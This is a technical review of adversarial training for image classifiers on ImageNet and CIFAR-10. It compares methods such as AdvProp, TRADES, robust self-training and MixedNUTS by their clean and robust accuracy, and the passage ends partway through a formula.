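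The type of one-step attack made a larger difference. After 90,000 updates, a network without adversarial training had 76.8 percent clean accuracy, compared with 76.3 percent for one trained on steps towards the least likely class and 74.9 percent for one trained on the fast gradient sign method. The network trained on the fast gradient sign method appeared extremely robust, with 83.2 percent accuracy on adversarial images at ε = 16, higher than on clean images. Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to what they call label leaking. The fast gradient sign method uses the true label to compute its step, and the resulting change to the image is so simple and predictable that the network can learn to recognise the label from it. They therefore recommend one-step attacks that do not use the true label.

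### What happens under stronger attacks

The table shows robustness to one-step attacks only. Adversarial training caused a small loss of clean accuracy but gave almost no protection against attacks that took more steps. Kurakin and colleagues attacked a network trained with k = 16 by taking repeated small steps towards the least likely class. At ε = 4, five steps cut its accuracy to 7.5 percent, compared with 5.5 percent for an ordinary network. At ε = 16, twenty steps cut it to 1.5 percent, compared with 0.7 percent. Against a repeated version of the fast gradient sign method at ε = 16, the adversarially trained network was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one, at 23.2 percent compared with 25.9 percent.

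It did have some value against attackers who cannot access the network and have to build adversarial images on their own network, hoping the images also fool the target. At ε = 16, images made with the fast gradient sign method on one copy of Inception v3 fooled a separately trained copy 56 percent of the time, compared with only 13 percent for images made with many steps towards the least likely class.

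Kurakin and colleagues also trained on iterative attacks, but clean accuracy fell significantly and the network did not become robust. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, had more success with the 152-layer network ResNet-152 and 30-step attacks at ε = 16. They kept every adversarial image in the batch and removed a growing share of the clean originals. The test attacks pushed each image towards a randomly chosen wrong class, using either 10 or 2,000 steps.

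| Clean originals kept in the batch | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 10 steps | Accuracy under 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 78.0% | 56.2% | 20.9% |
| 80% | 77.4% | 56.8% | 20.3% |
| 60% | 75.5% | 54.6% | 15.3% |
| 40% | 73.9% | 54.1% | 29.1% |
| 20% | 68.0% | 54.6% | 32.1% |
| 0% | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |

An ordinary ResNet-152 had 78.9 percent clean accuracy. Training on an even mix of clean and adversarial images lowered that by about one point and gave over 50 percent accuracy under the 10-step attack, but much of this robustness disappeared under the 2,000-step attack. Removing all the clean images raised accuracy under the 2,000-step attack by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by 16.

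The number of attack steps used in training mattered most for the mixed batches. When training used 5-step attacks, the model trained on an even mix of clean and adversarial images had 78.6 percent accuracy on clean images and 41.5 percent against a 10-step attack, but zero against a 2,000-step attack. The model trained only on adversarial images, also with 5-step attacks, still had 35.9 percent accuracy against the 2,000-step attack.

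### Batch normalisation in a mixed batch

Xie and Yuille trace much of this weakness to batch normalisation, a standard component of image classifiers. It subtracts each internal feature's average over the batch and divides by the standard deviation. At test time, the network instead uses averages stored during training.

Suppose a feature averages 0 on clean images and 2 on adversarial ones, with a variance of 1 for both. In an evenly mixed batch, the average is 1 and the variance is 2. After normalisation, clean images centre on about −0.7 and adversarial images on about +0.7, and the later layers have to handle both. If each kind were normalised with its own statistics, both would centre on 0.

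Xie and Yuille therefore built a network with two sets of normalisation layers, one for clean images and one for adversarial images, and shared all the other layers. With the clean set, the network had 79.3 percent clean accuracy, slightly more than an ordinary network. With the adversarial set, it had 64.4 percent clean accuracy and 38.3 percent accuracy under the 2,000-step attack. Users cannot get both 79.3 percent on clean images and 38.3 percent under attack, because nothing marks an incoming image as clean or adversarial.

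Another remedy is group normalisation, which computes its averages within each image, so the rest of the batch has no effect. A group-normalised network trained on an even mix of clean and adversarial images had 67.5 percent accuracy on clean images and 39.0 percent under the 2,000-step attack. The network trained only on adversarial images with batch normalisation was almost equally robust, but its clean accuracy was 5 points lower. This suggests that clean images need not weaken robustness if the network normalises them properly. However, some of the gain could come from group normalisation itself, since Xie and Yuille did not report results for a group-normalised network trained only on adversarial images.

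These results seem to contradict Kurakin and colleagues, who found it important to put clean and adversarial images in the same batch when using batch normalisation. But they trained on much weaker attacks, which probably leave an image's internal features closer to those of a clean image. Xie and Yuille found that networks trained on mixed batches withstood strong attacks when ε was 8 instead of 16.

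### AdvProp: using adversarial images to raise clean accuracy

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, used separate normalisation to improve performance on ordinary images. Their method, AdvProp, works as follows:

1. Take a batch of clean images.
2. Attack every image in it, with the network using its auxiliary normalisation layers, which are reserved for adversarial images.
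3. Run the clean images through the network with the main normalisation layers, and the attacked images with the auxiliary ones.
4. Add the two losses with equal weight and update the parameters, most of which both kinds of image share.
5. After training, discard the auxiliary layers and use the main ones for every image.

The attacked images are therefore added to the clean ones rather than replacing them. They influence what the shared layers learn, but the finished network uses statistics from clean images only.

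Xie and colleagues also trained on the same kind of mixture with a single set of normalisation layers, to test whether the separate statistics mattered. The table shows clean accuracy on ImageNet when the training attacks used ε = 4. At the time, EfficientNet-B7 was the most accurate ImageNet classifier trained without extra data.

| Network | Ordinary training | Mixed batch, shared statistics | AdvProp |
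|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | 77.0% | 79.8% |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | 77.9% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |

For the three ResNets, separate statistics turned an accuracy loss of 1.4 to 3.2 points into a gain of 0.4 to 0.8. For EfficientNet-B7, the mixture helped even with shared statistics, and separating them added only 0.1 points. Xie and colleagues suggest that larger networks are better at representing clean and adversarial images in a common way, and note that their attacks were much weaker than the ε = 16 attacks often used in earlier experiments. The large ResNet-200 still lost accuracy with shared statistics, so size doesn't fully explain the difference.

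The gains were greater on edge cases. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult but unaltered photographs, AdvProp raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7 from 37.7 to 44.7 percent. With shared statistics, the same network reached 40.4 percent. AdvProp also raised the network's accuracy on images in another artistic style from 21.8 to 26.6 percent, and reduced its errors on images with blur, noise and similar damage.

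The attack strength (ε) that gave the best clean accuracy depended on the size of the network. EfficientNet-B0, the smallest in its family, had 77.6 percent clean accuracy when trained with ε = 1 and 77.1 percent with ε = 4. The larger EfficientNet-B7 did slightly better with ε = 4, at 85.2 percent, than with ε = 1, at 85.0 percent.

Xie and colleagues also tried a simpler curriculum, training on adversarial images for 175 epochs (passes through the dataset) and then finishing on clean ones. Compared with ordinary training, this raised clean accuracy by 0.3 points for EfficientNet-B7 but lowered it by 0.2 points for the smaller EfficientNet-B3. AdvProp did better on both networks, possibly because the curriculum's final clean phase overwrites some of what the network has learned from the adversarial images.

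Xie and colleagues tested AdvProp on clean, damaged and naturally difficult images but not under attack, so their results do not show that a network can gain robustness without losing clean accuracy. The finished network also lacks the adversarial statistics that gave Xie and Yuille's network its robustness. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) describes a method for developers who want robustness. Like AdvProp, it keeps separate statistics for clean and adversarial images during training, but it then uses only the adversarial set for all test images.

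### Cheaper versions

AdvProp takes about seven times as much computation as ordinary training. For each clean image, it makes five passes through the network to build the attack, one to train on the attacked image and one to train on the original. In *Fast AdvProp*, Mei, Han and colleagues (2022) tested how much of the benefit remains with less computation. All their figures below are for ResNet-50.

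| Training method | Computation | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1× | 76.2% |
| AdvProp, five-step attacks | 7× | 77.0% |
| AdvProp, one-step attacks | 3× | 77.5% |
| AdvProp, one-step attacks on 20% of images | 1.2× | 76.6% |
| Fast AdvProp | 1× | 76.5% |
| AdvProp, five-step attacks, fewer epochs | 1× | 66.8% |

In the 20 percent version, adversarial images replace clean ones, as they did for Kurakin and colleagues. Fast AdvProp also trains the network with the gradients computed while building the attack, and shortens the run until it uses no more compute than ordinary training. With equal compute, it has a small gain of 0.3 points over ordinary training. The original AdvProp was 9 points worse than ordinary training, because that compute allowed only 15 epochs instead of 105.

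*MixProp* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2022) fills the auxiliary batch with mixup images instead of adversarial ones. Each mixup image blends two training photographs. If an image is 70 percent cat and 30 percent truck, the loss weights the two labels in the same proportion. Making these images requires no gradients, so it adds almost no computation.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary | Mixup alone | AdvProp | MixProp |
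|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 18 layers | 75.7% | 77.5% | 75.1% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 50 layers | 77.1% | 78.6% | 76.7% | 79.7% |
| ImageNet-100, 18 layers | 83.4% | 84.1% | 83.8% | 84.6% |
| ImageNet-100, 50 layers | 84.8% | 84.9% | 86.2% | 85.6% |

MixProp had the highest clean accuracy in three of the four comparisons, although mixup without separate statistics accounted for much of the gain on CIFAR-100. AdvProp was still ahead with the larger network on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with a hundred classes, but it fell below ordinary training on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues think adversarial images help a network find the labelled object among other things in the picture, which matters less on CIFAR-100, where the object fills most of the image. A developer who wants only clean accuracy may therefore not need adversarial images. However, MixProp is not a defence against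 attacks, because the network never trains on them.

### Current accuracy on ImageNet

Robust ImageNet classifiers are now much more accurate than those of 2019, both on clean images and under attack. Bunzel found that robust models on RobustBench published in 2019 averaged 62.6 percent clean accuracy, while those published in 2024, the year of the newest entries, averaged 77.4 percent. The most robust model had 78.8 percent accuracy on clean images and 62.1 percent under AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255.

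*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested four strong models on the same 1,000 images. The largest model in the table below comes from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which tested robustness on 5,000 images. All the models were tested with AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
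|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 45 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 197 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | 1 billion | 83.9% | 71.0% |

At the same budget, five small attack steps reduced the accuracy of Kurakin and colleagues' network to 7.5 percent. Clean and robust accuracy rise together down the table, but the models also differ in architecture, training schedule and data, so the table does not isolate the effect of size. It also does not show how much clean accuracy each model lost in becoming robust; measuring that would require an ordinarily trained version of the same network.

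Wang and colleagues trained the billion-parameter model on more than a billion captioned images from the web, and then on ImageNet. They computed the loss only on attacked images, so k from the earlier experiment equals the batch size here. They trained in two stages to keep the computation manageable. The long first stage used small images and two-step attacks, and the short second stage used larger images and three-step attacks.

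Different numbers of attack steps were tested on the smaller ViT-B/16, with robustness measured by a 20-step attack. With three-step attacks in the second stage, using three steps instead of one in the first stage doubled the first stage's computation per image and lowered clean accuracy from 73.0 to 71.8 percent, while robust accuracy stayed at 52.5 percent. One-step attacks were therefore the better choice early in training. In the second stage, going from one step to three raised robust accuracy from 50.6 to 52.5 percent but lowered clean accuracy from 75.0 to 73.0 percent.

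Smaller improvements are also possible without web-scale data. *Generalist++* (2025) reports an adversarial training method that raised the clean accuracy of a robust ResNet-50 from 64.0 to 65.5 percent and its accuracy under AutoAttack by about 0.9 points.

Large-scale adversarial training has also spread to models that match images with text. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, can classify photographs by comparing them with written class names, without training on ImageNet's labels. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained such a model on attacked web images from the start. Its clean accuracy on ImageNet was 74.8 percent, compared with 76.6 percent for OpenAI's best CLIP model in the comparison. Under attacks with a budget of 4/255, its accuracy was 60.0 percent and that of OpenAI's model was zero. The new model was larger and had more training data, so training on attacked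 images may lower clean accuracy by more than 1.8 points.

The gap was much wider on edge cases. On ImageNet-A, the robust model had 46.1 percent accuracy and OpenAI's had 77.5 percent. Adversarial training may not be responsible for this gap, because another CLIP model, trained on a different web dataset without attacks, had 46.5 percent.

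## CIFAR-10: loss weights, extra data and larger models

The trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness is best documented on CIFAR-10. Its small images make adversarial training computationally practical, and most experiments use the same perturbation limit, 8/255. Raghunathan and colleagues compared three training methods using a 20-step PGD attack. All three used WideResNet-28-10, a 28-layer network with layers ten times as wide as in the basic design.

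| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |

The method of Mądry and colleagues, which trains only on attacked images, gained 45 points of robust accuracy and lost 7.9 points of clean accuracy. TRADES gained another 9.6 points of robust accuracy and lost another 3.3 points of clean accuracy.

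### TRADES and its weight

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derive TRADES from the robust error, the share of images that an attacker can make the model misclassify. They split it into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

The natural error is the share of images that the model misclassifies without an attack. The boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, so a permitted change can make the model misclassify them. In the table above, ordinary training has a natural error of 4.8 percent and a boundary error of 94.4 percent. The method of Mądry and colleagues has errors of 12.7 and 41.5 percent, and TRADES has 16.0 and 28.6 percent.

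Reducing one part of the robust error can increase the other. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct class alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes exactly has no natural error, but its robust error is 100 percent because every input is within ε of another stripe. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack, because it has no boundary to cross. An attack in this example can change an input's true class, unlike the usual attacks on photographs.

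TRADES has a separate loss term for each part of the error:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ L(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x')) \right]$$

Here f_θ(x) is the model's output. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second measures how far an attacker can move the output from the model's output on the clean image, and β sets its weight. In TRADES, the label appears only in the first term, so the second favors a stable output even on images the model gets wrong. Kurakin and colleagues instead compared the output on each attacked image with the true label.

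Each training step first searches for the attacked image x′, starting from the clean image plus a small amount of random noise. The noise is needed because the gradient of the second term is zero at the clean image. Ten PGD steps increase the difference between the model's outputs for the clean and attacked images, and training then updates the model's parameters on the sum of both terms. Zhang and colleagues report that adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

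Training cannot minimise the two errors directly, because each image is classified either correctly or incorrectly and a tiny change in the parameters usually changes neither error. For problems with two classes, Zhang and colleagues prove that smooth losses of this kind give an upper limit on how far the robust error exceeds the lowest possible natural error. They also prove that no tighter limit holds for every dataset and classifier. On handwritten 1s and 3s, the limit was about 1.2 percent, roughly twice the robust error they measured.

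They then trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with different values of β and tested it with a 20-step attack.

| Weight on the robustness term (β) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 4 | 82.9% | 50.3% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As the weight rises, each point of robust accuracy gained comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 added 11 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points. Going from 1 to 2 lowered clean accuracy by about the same amount but added only 3.5 points of robust accuracy, and going from 4 to 5 added 0.4 points for a loss of 1.2. On handwritten digits, an easier task, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

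With the larger WideResNet-34-10 and a weight of 1, TRADES outperformed the method of Mądry and colleagues on both clean accuracy (88.6 versus 87.3 percent) and robust accuracy (49.1 versus 47.0 percent). With a weight of 6, its clean accuracy fell to 84.9 percent and its robust accuracy rose to 56.6 percent.

### Robust self-training with unlabelled images

Extra images can improve both accuracies, even without human labels. Raghunathan and colleagues tested robust self-training, which works as follows:

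1. Train an ordinary model on the 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images.
2. Use that model to label 500,000 further images.
3. Train a new model on both sets, with an ordinary loss and a robust loss on each.

The final step minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

$$a\,L_{\text{ordinary}}^{\text{labelled}} + b\,L_{\text{robust}}^{\text{labelled}} + c\,L_{\text{ordinary}}^{\text{unlabelled}} + d\,L_{\text{robust}}^{\text{unlabelled}}$$

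Although fragile, the ordinary model is accurate on clean images, so its labels are mostly right. Training the new model to reproduce them brings its clean accuracy closer to the ordinary model's, while the robust loss makes its answers stable under attack. The robust loss can come from the method of Mądry and colleagues or from TRADES. The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy.

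| Training method | Labelled images only | With 500,000 unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% / 0.8% | 96.4% / 0.3% |
| Adversarial (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.3% / 45.8% | 91.8% / 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% / 55.4% | 89.7% / 63.1% |

The extra images raised the clean accuracy of both robust methods by about 5 points and their robust accuracy by 8 to 13 points. They also improved the ordinary network, so the fair comparison is within the last column. In that comparison, the drop in clean accuracy shrank from 7.9 to 4.6 points for the method of Mądry and colleagues and from 11.2 to 6.7 points for TRADES.

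Both losses on the unlabelled images matter. Ordinary self-training, which only fits the ordinary model's labels, left the network with no defence against adversarial attacks. Rewarding only stable outputs, without using those labels, gave 83.2 percent clean and 56.5 percent robust accuracy, about the same as TRADES without extra images.

Self-training improved clean accuracy about three times as much when labelled images were scarce as when they were plentiful. Scarcity is also when adversarial training reduces clean accuracy most. When attackers were limited to small perturbations, the self-trained networks beat ordinary ones on clean images at every training-set size, although the ordinary networks had no unlabelled images. This fits the paper's theory, in which robust self-training never raises the error on ordinary inputs.

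How much clean accuracy falls also depends on the kind of attack. Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks to withstand rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's width. An ordinary network had 94.6 percent clean accuracy and 0.2 percent under the worst rotation and shift. Training on the worst of ten random choices for each image raised these to 95.0 and 73.9 percent, and self-training raised them further to 95.8 and 75.1 percent. Training for robustness to rotation did not reduce clean accuracy, perhaps because rotated photographs are useful training examples in their own right.

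### Early results under stronger attacks

The robust accuracies so far come from PGD attacks, which are weaker than the now widely used AutoAttack suite. RobustBench lists AutoAttack results for the same methods at nearly the same budget.

| Method | Robust accuracy under 20-step PGD | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.0% | 44.0% |
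| TRADES | 56.6% | 53.1% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | 63.1% | 59.5% |

Each figure drops by 3 to 4 points, and the order stays the same. Running the same attack for more steps would not have revealed these drops. When Zhang and colleagues increased the steps from 20 to 1,000, the robust accuracy of TRADES fell by only 0.2 points.

Other defences lose far more accuracy when tested with AutoAttack instead of PGD. *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training* (Levi and Kontorovich, 2023) lists CAT, which adapts the attack strength to each image, with 73.4 percent accuracy under PGD and 34.8 percent under AutoAttack.

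AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, therefore invites researchers to submit attacks designed for particular defences. One listed network had 71.3 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, but 64.2 percent when researchers also tested it on adversarial images built against a related network. The leaderboard ranks models by the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced.

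### Generated images and larger networks

Developers later replaced collected photographs with images from generative models, which can supply any number of new examples. RobustBench includes networks of several sizes from two 2021 papers. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* used 1 million generated images, and *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* used 100 million. The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy.

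| Network | 1 million generated images | 100 million generated images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.5% / 56.7% | 87.4% / 58.5% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 87.3% / 60.7% | 87.5% / 63.4% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 88.5% / 64.2% | 88.7% / 66.1% |

Larger networks did better on both measures. With 1 million images, moving from the smallest network to the largest in the table added 5 points of clean accuracy and 7.5 points of robust accuracy. An even deeper network, with 106 layers, added only 0.4 points of robust accuracy and no clean accuracy. Using a hundred times as many generated images raised robust accuracy by 2 to 3 points, but clearly helped clean accuracy only in the smallest network. The two papers may differ in other parts of their training, so comparing the columns does not isolate the effect of the number of images.

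The quality of the generated images seems to matter more than their number. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) trained a WideResNet-70-16 with 50 million images from a newer generator and reached 93.3 percent clean and 70.7 percent robust accuracy. Both figures are 4.5 points higher than the same architecture reached with 100 million images from an older generator.

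In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues studied how robustness grows with the resources used for training. They used 300 million generated images. Their WideResNet-82-8 had 93.1 percent clean and 71.6 percent robust accuracy, and their larger WideResNet-94-16 had 93.7 and 73.7 percent.

The larger network still led RobustBench in April 2026. The table shows its position alongside other entries.

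| Model | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | 300 million generated | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 50 million generated | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (2021) | Collected photographs | 92.2% | 66.6% |
| WideResNet-34-20 (2024) | None | 86.1% | 58.1% |
| WideResNet-34-10 (Mądry and colleagues) | None | 87.1% | 44.0% |
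| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | None | 94.8% | 0% |

The best robust accuracy has risen by almost 30 points since the work of Mądry and colleagues, and the leading model's clean accuracy is 6.5 points higher than that of their network. Most of this progress came with extra images and larger networks. The fourth row shows the most robust listed model trained only on CIFAR-10's own images, and its clean accuracy is still 1 point below that of their network.

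The leading model is 1.1 points behind the ordinary network in the last row, but this gap understates how much accuracy is lost to robustness, because the ordinary network is much smaller and had no extra images. An ordinary ResNet-152 pretrained on a large set of other photographs reaches 98.5 percent. The large robust networks also take a lot of computation to run. A WideResNet-70-16 needs about 78 billion arithmetic operations per image, compared with 30 billion for that ResNet-152.

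Developers who adapt an existing model without such resources still give up much clean accuracy for robustness. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) started with an image transformer pretrained on ImageNet that had 96.3 percent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0 percent under AutoAttack. Adversarial training of all its parameters gave 85.0 percent clean and 41.2 percent robust accuracy, and TRADES gave 86.2 and 41.4 percent.

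Wang and colleagues then updated only the 5 percent of parameters with the largest adversarial gradients, choosing them from the transformer's main layers. They expected this to preserve more of the pretrained model, but clean accuracy fell by a further 2.5 points with standard adversarial training. With the TRADES loss, it rose by 0.8 points to 87.0 percent, while robust accuracy fell by 0.3 points. The method reduced peak memory by about 15 percent but did not shorten training, and they acknowledge that it does not eliminate the tradeoff.

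### Combining an accurate network with a robust one

Another approach is to keep two networks and combine their predictions. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, do this without further training. For each class i, the combined score is

$$(1-\alpha)\,p_i^{\text{accurate}} + \alpha\,p_i^{\text{robust}}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} \le \alpha \le 1$$

where each p is the probability that one of the networks assigns to the class. The method relies on a difference in confidence. Robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack, whereas an ordinary network is often extremely confident when an attack has fooled it. Bai and colleagues therefore ignore the ordinary network's confidence and assign a probability of 1 to whichever class it prefers.

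The robust network's prediction then stands if it leads every other class by more than (1 − α)/α, which is about 0.11 when α = 0.9. Suppose the ordinary network predicts "dog", while the robust network gives "cat" 0.60 and "dog" 0.30. The combined scores are 0.54 for "cat" and 0.37 for "dog", so the final prediction is "cat". If the robust network had given "cat" 0.45 and "dog" 0.40, the combined scores would be about 0.41 and 0.46, and the final prediction would be "dog". On clean images, the ordinary network can therefore correct many of the robust network's mistakes where its lead is small.

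Bai and colleagues also transform the robust network's outputs to make its confident predictions more confident and its less confident ones even less so. They search for the transformation's three parameters and α together, maximising clean accuracy while keeping a chosen share of the robust network's robustness, 98.5 percent in the main CIFAR-10 experiment. The search takes under ten seconds on a laptop, but they must first attack the robust network on about a thousand images, which took roughly an hour on one graphics processor for CIFAR-100.

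| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Operations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate network | 98.5% | 0% | 30 billion |
| Robust network | 93.3% | 71.1% | 121 billion |
| MixedNUTS | 95.2% | 69.7% | 151 billion |

The mixture gained 1.9 points of clean accuracy over the robust network and lost 1.4 points under attack. On CIFAR-100, where robust networks lose more clean accuracy, it gained 7.9 points and lost 0.9 under attack. Running both networks takes 25 percent more computation than running the robust one alone, and storing them takes nearly twice as much memory. The accurate network also had extra pretraining data, which may account for part of the gain.

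Assigning a probability of 1 to a single class removes the gradient that most attacks follow, so standard tests could overestimate the mixture's robustness. Bai and colleagues built a smooth version of the mixture to guide their attacks, and they measured the robust accuracy above with this stronger test.

Developers can also change the balance after training by repeating the search with a different robustness target. Bai and colleagues plotted the resulting tradeoff curve on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and found it well above the curve for TRADES networks trained at several weights. A larger TRADES network, matched to the size of the mixture, did no better than the smaller one, though Bai and colleagues suspect its training schedule did not suit its size.

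Networks can also be combined during training. Generalist, an earlier method that Levi and Kontorovich include in their comparison, trains one network on clean images and another for robustness, and periodically combines their parameters into a single network. Without extra data, it reached 91.0 percent accuracy on clean images and 52.9 percent under AutoAttack. TRADES was almost as robust but 6 points less accurate on clean images. Generalist ends with one network, so it adds no computation to each prediction.

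### Separate classes for attacked images

Levi and Kontorovich double the number of classes in a single network, so for CIFAR-10 it has 20 outputs, such as "cat" and "attacked cat". During training, they attack each image towards a randomly chosen wrong class and label the result as the attacked version of its true class. At test time, they pick the most probable of the 20 outputs and count "attacked cat" as "cat". They argue that two simple boundaries, one for clean cats and one for attacked cats, may be easier to learn than one complicated boundary around both.

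Levi and Kontorovich's WideResNet-34-10 had 95.0 percent clean accuracy, compared with 95.4 percent for an ordinary network. Its accuracy under PGD was 54.6 percent, about the same as with standard adversarial training, so it seemed to gain robustness with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Under AutoAttack, however, its accuracy fell to 40.1 percent, compared with 51.5 percent for standard adversarial training. They suggest that the attacked classes fit PGD too closely, because PGD produced all the training examples for those classes.

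They also varied the weight on the attacked classes and measured robustness with AutoAttack.

| Weight on attacked classes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96.8% | 18.4% |
| 0.5 | 95.7% | 34.6% |
| 1 | 95.0% | 40.1% |
| 2 | 93.5% | 43.0% |
| 8 | 92.6% | 45.9% |

With low loss weights, the split-class network was more accurate on clean images than the ordinary network and still had some robustness. TRADES could not match these clean accuracies without losing almost all of its robustness. But the split-class network did not reach the 53 percent robust accuracy of TRADES at any weight, and training became unstable at weights above 10. The method therefore suits developers who can give up very little clean accuracy and will accept moderate robustness. It adds very few parameters and takes up to 3 percent longer to train than TRADES.

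### Models with an adjustable setting

A conditional model lets the user choose the balance each time the model runs. One earlier design, once-for-all adversarial training, adds small layers throughout the network that adjust its internal features according to the user's setting. These layers take up memory and slow the network down. Kundu, Pedram and colleagues (2022), in *A Fast and Efficient Conditional Learning for Tunable Trade-off*, replace them with noise added to the network's existing weights:

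$$\hat{w} = w + s\,\alpha\,\eta$$

Here w is a weight, η is random noise with the same spread as the weights in its layer, and α is a noise level that the network learns for each layer. The switch s is 0 for clean images and 1 for attacked ones. Half of each training batch is clean and uses the original weights, and the other half is attacked and uses the noisy weights. As in the network of Xie and Yuille, each half has its own normalisation layers. After training, the user can set s to values between 0 and 1.

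With s = 0, their ResNet-34 had 94.8 percent clean accuracy and 22.5 percent accuracy under a PGD attack. With s = 1, it had 89.1 and 56.7 percent. The network needed 21 megabytes of storage, compared with 31 for the once-for-all design, and trained up to 1.4 times as fast. Developers also need only one training run, instead of one for each balance between clean and robust accuracy. But as with Xie and Yuille's network, the user cannot have the best clean accuracy and the best robust accuracy at the same time.

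## CIFAR-10: which images to attack, how strongly and when

Most of the CIFAR-10 methods above attack every image with the same budget throughout training. Developers can instead start with weak attacks and strengthen them, or attack some images more weakly than others, without changing the dataset. They do this to lose less clean accuracy, by not training for robustness where the network cannot yet learn it or where it may be impossible.

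### From weak attacks to strong ones

Cai, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, suspected that strong attacks from the start make a network overfit to those attacks. They divide training on CIFAR-10 into lessons numbered 0 to 7:

1. In lesson 0, train on clean images.
2. In lesson k, train on images attacked with k PGD steps.
3. After each epoch, measure the share of validation images that the network gets right under every attack of up to k steps.
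4. When that share has not risen for ten epochs, return to the best parameters so far and begin the next lesson.

One problem was that networks forgot earlier lessons. On house numbers (SVHN), one network's accuracy against six-step attacks fell from almost 100 percent after lesson 7 to less than 10 percent during lesson 9. Cai and colleagues therefore mixed the batches so that lesson k contained equal numbers of images attacked with 0, 1, and so on up to k steps. They also rounded every pixel to one of 16 values before it entered the network, which leaves the attacker fewer images to choose from.

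The table gives results for DenseNet-161 on CIFAR-10. An image counts as correct only if the network withstands every attack in a set that includes PGD with up to 100 steps and attacks built without access to the network.

| Training method | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.2% |
| Standard adversarial training, rounding | 47.0% |
| Curriculum | 41.4% |
| Curriculum, mixed batches | 1.2% |
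| Curriculum, rounding | 61.3% |
| Mixed batches, rounding, no curriculum | 35.3% |
| Curriculum, mixed batches, rounding | 69.3% |

With all three parts, clean accuracy was 90.4 percent, compared with 95.7 percent for ordinary training. Cai and colleagues don't report clean accuracy for standard adversarial training, so it is unclear from their figures whether the curriculum reduced the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training.

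The robustness is also doubtful. Rounding removes the gradient that most attacks follow, and without rounding the curriculum did worse than standard adversarial training. A later comparison on WideResNet-32-10, reprinted in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020), supports this doubt. The curriculum reached 77.4 percent clean accuracy and 46.1 percent under 20-step PGD, compared with 87.3 and 45.8 percent for standard adversarial training.

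Those results come from *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021), first published in 2019, which proposes a different curriculum. It rejects the number of steps as a measure of strength, because extra steps can overshoot. Its own measure is

$$c(x) = \epsilon\,\|g\|_1 - (x - x_0)\cdot g$$

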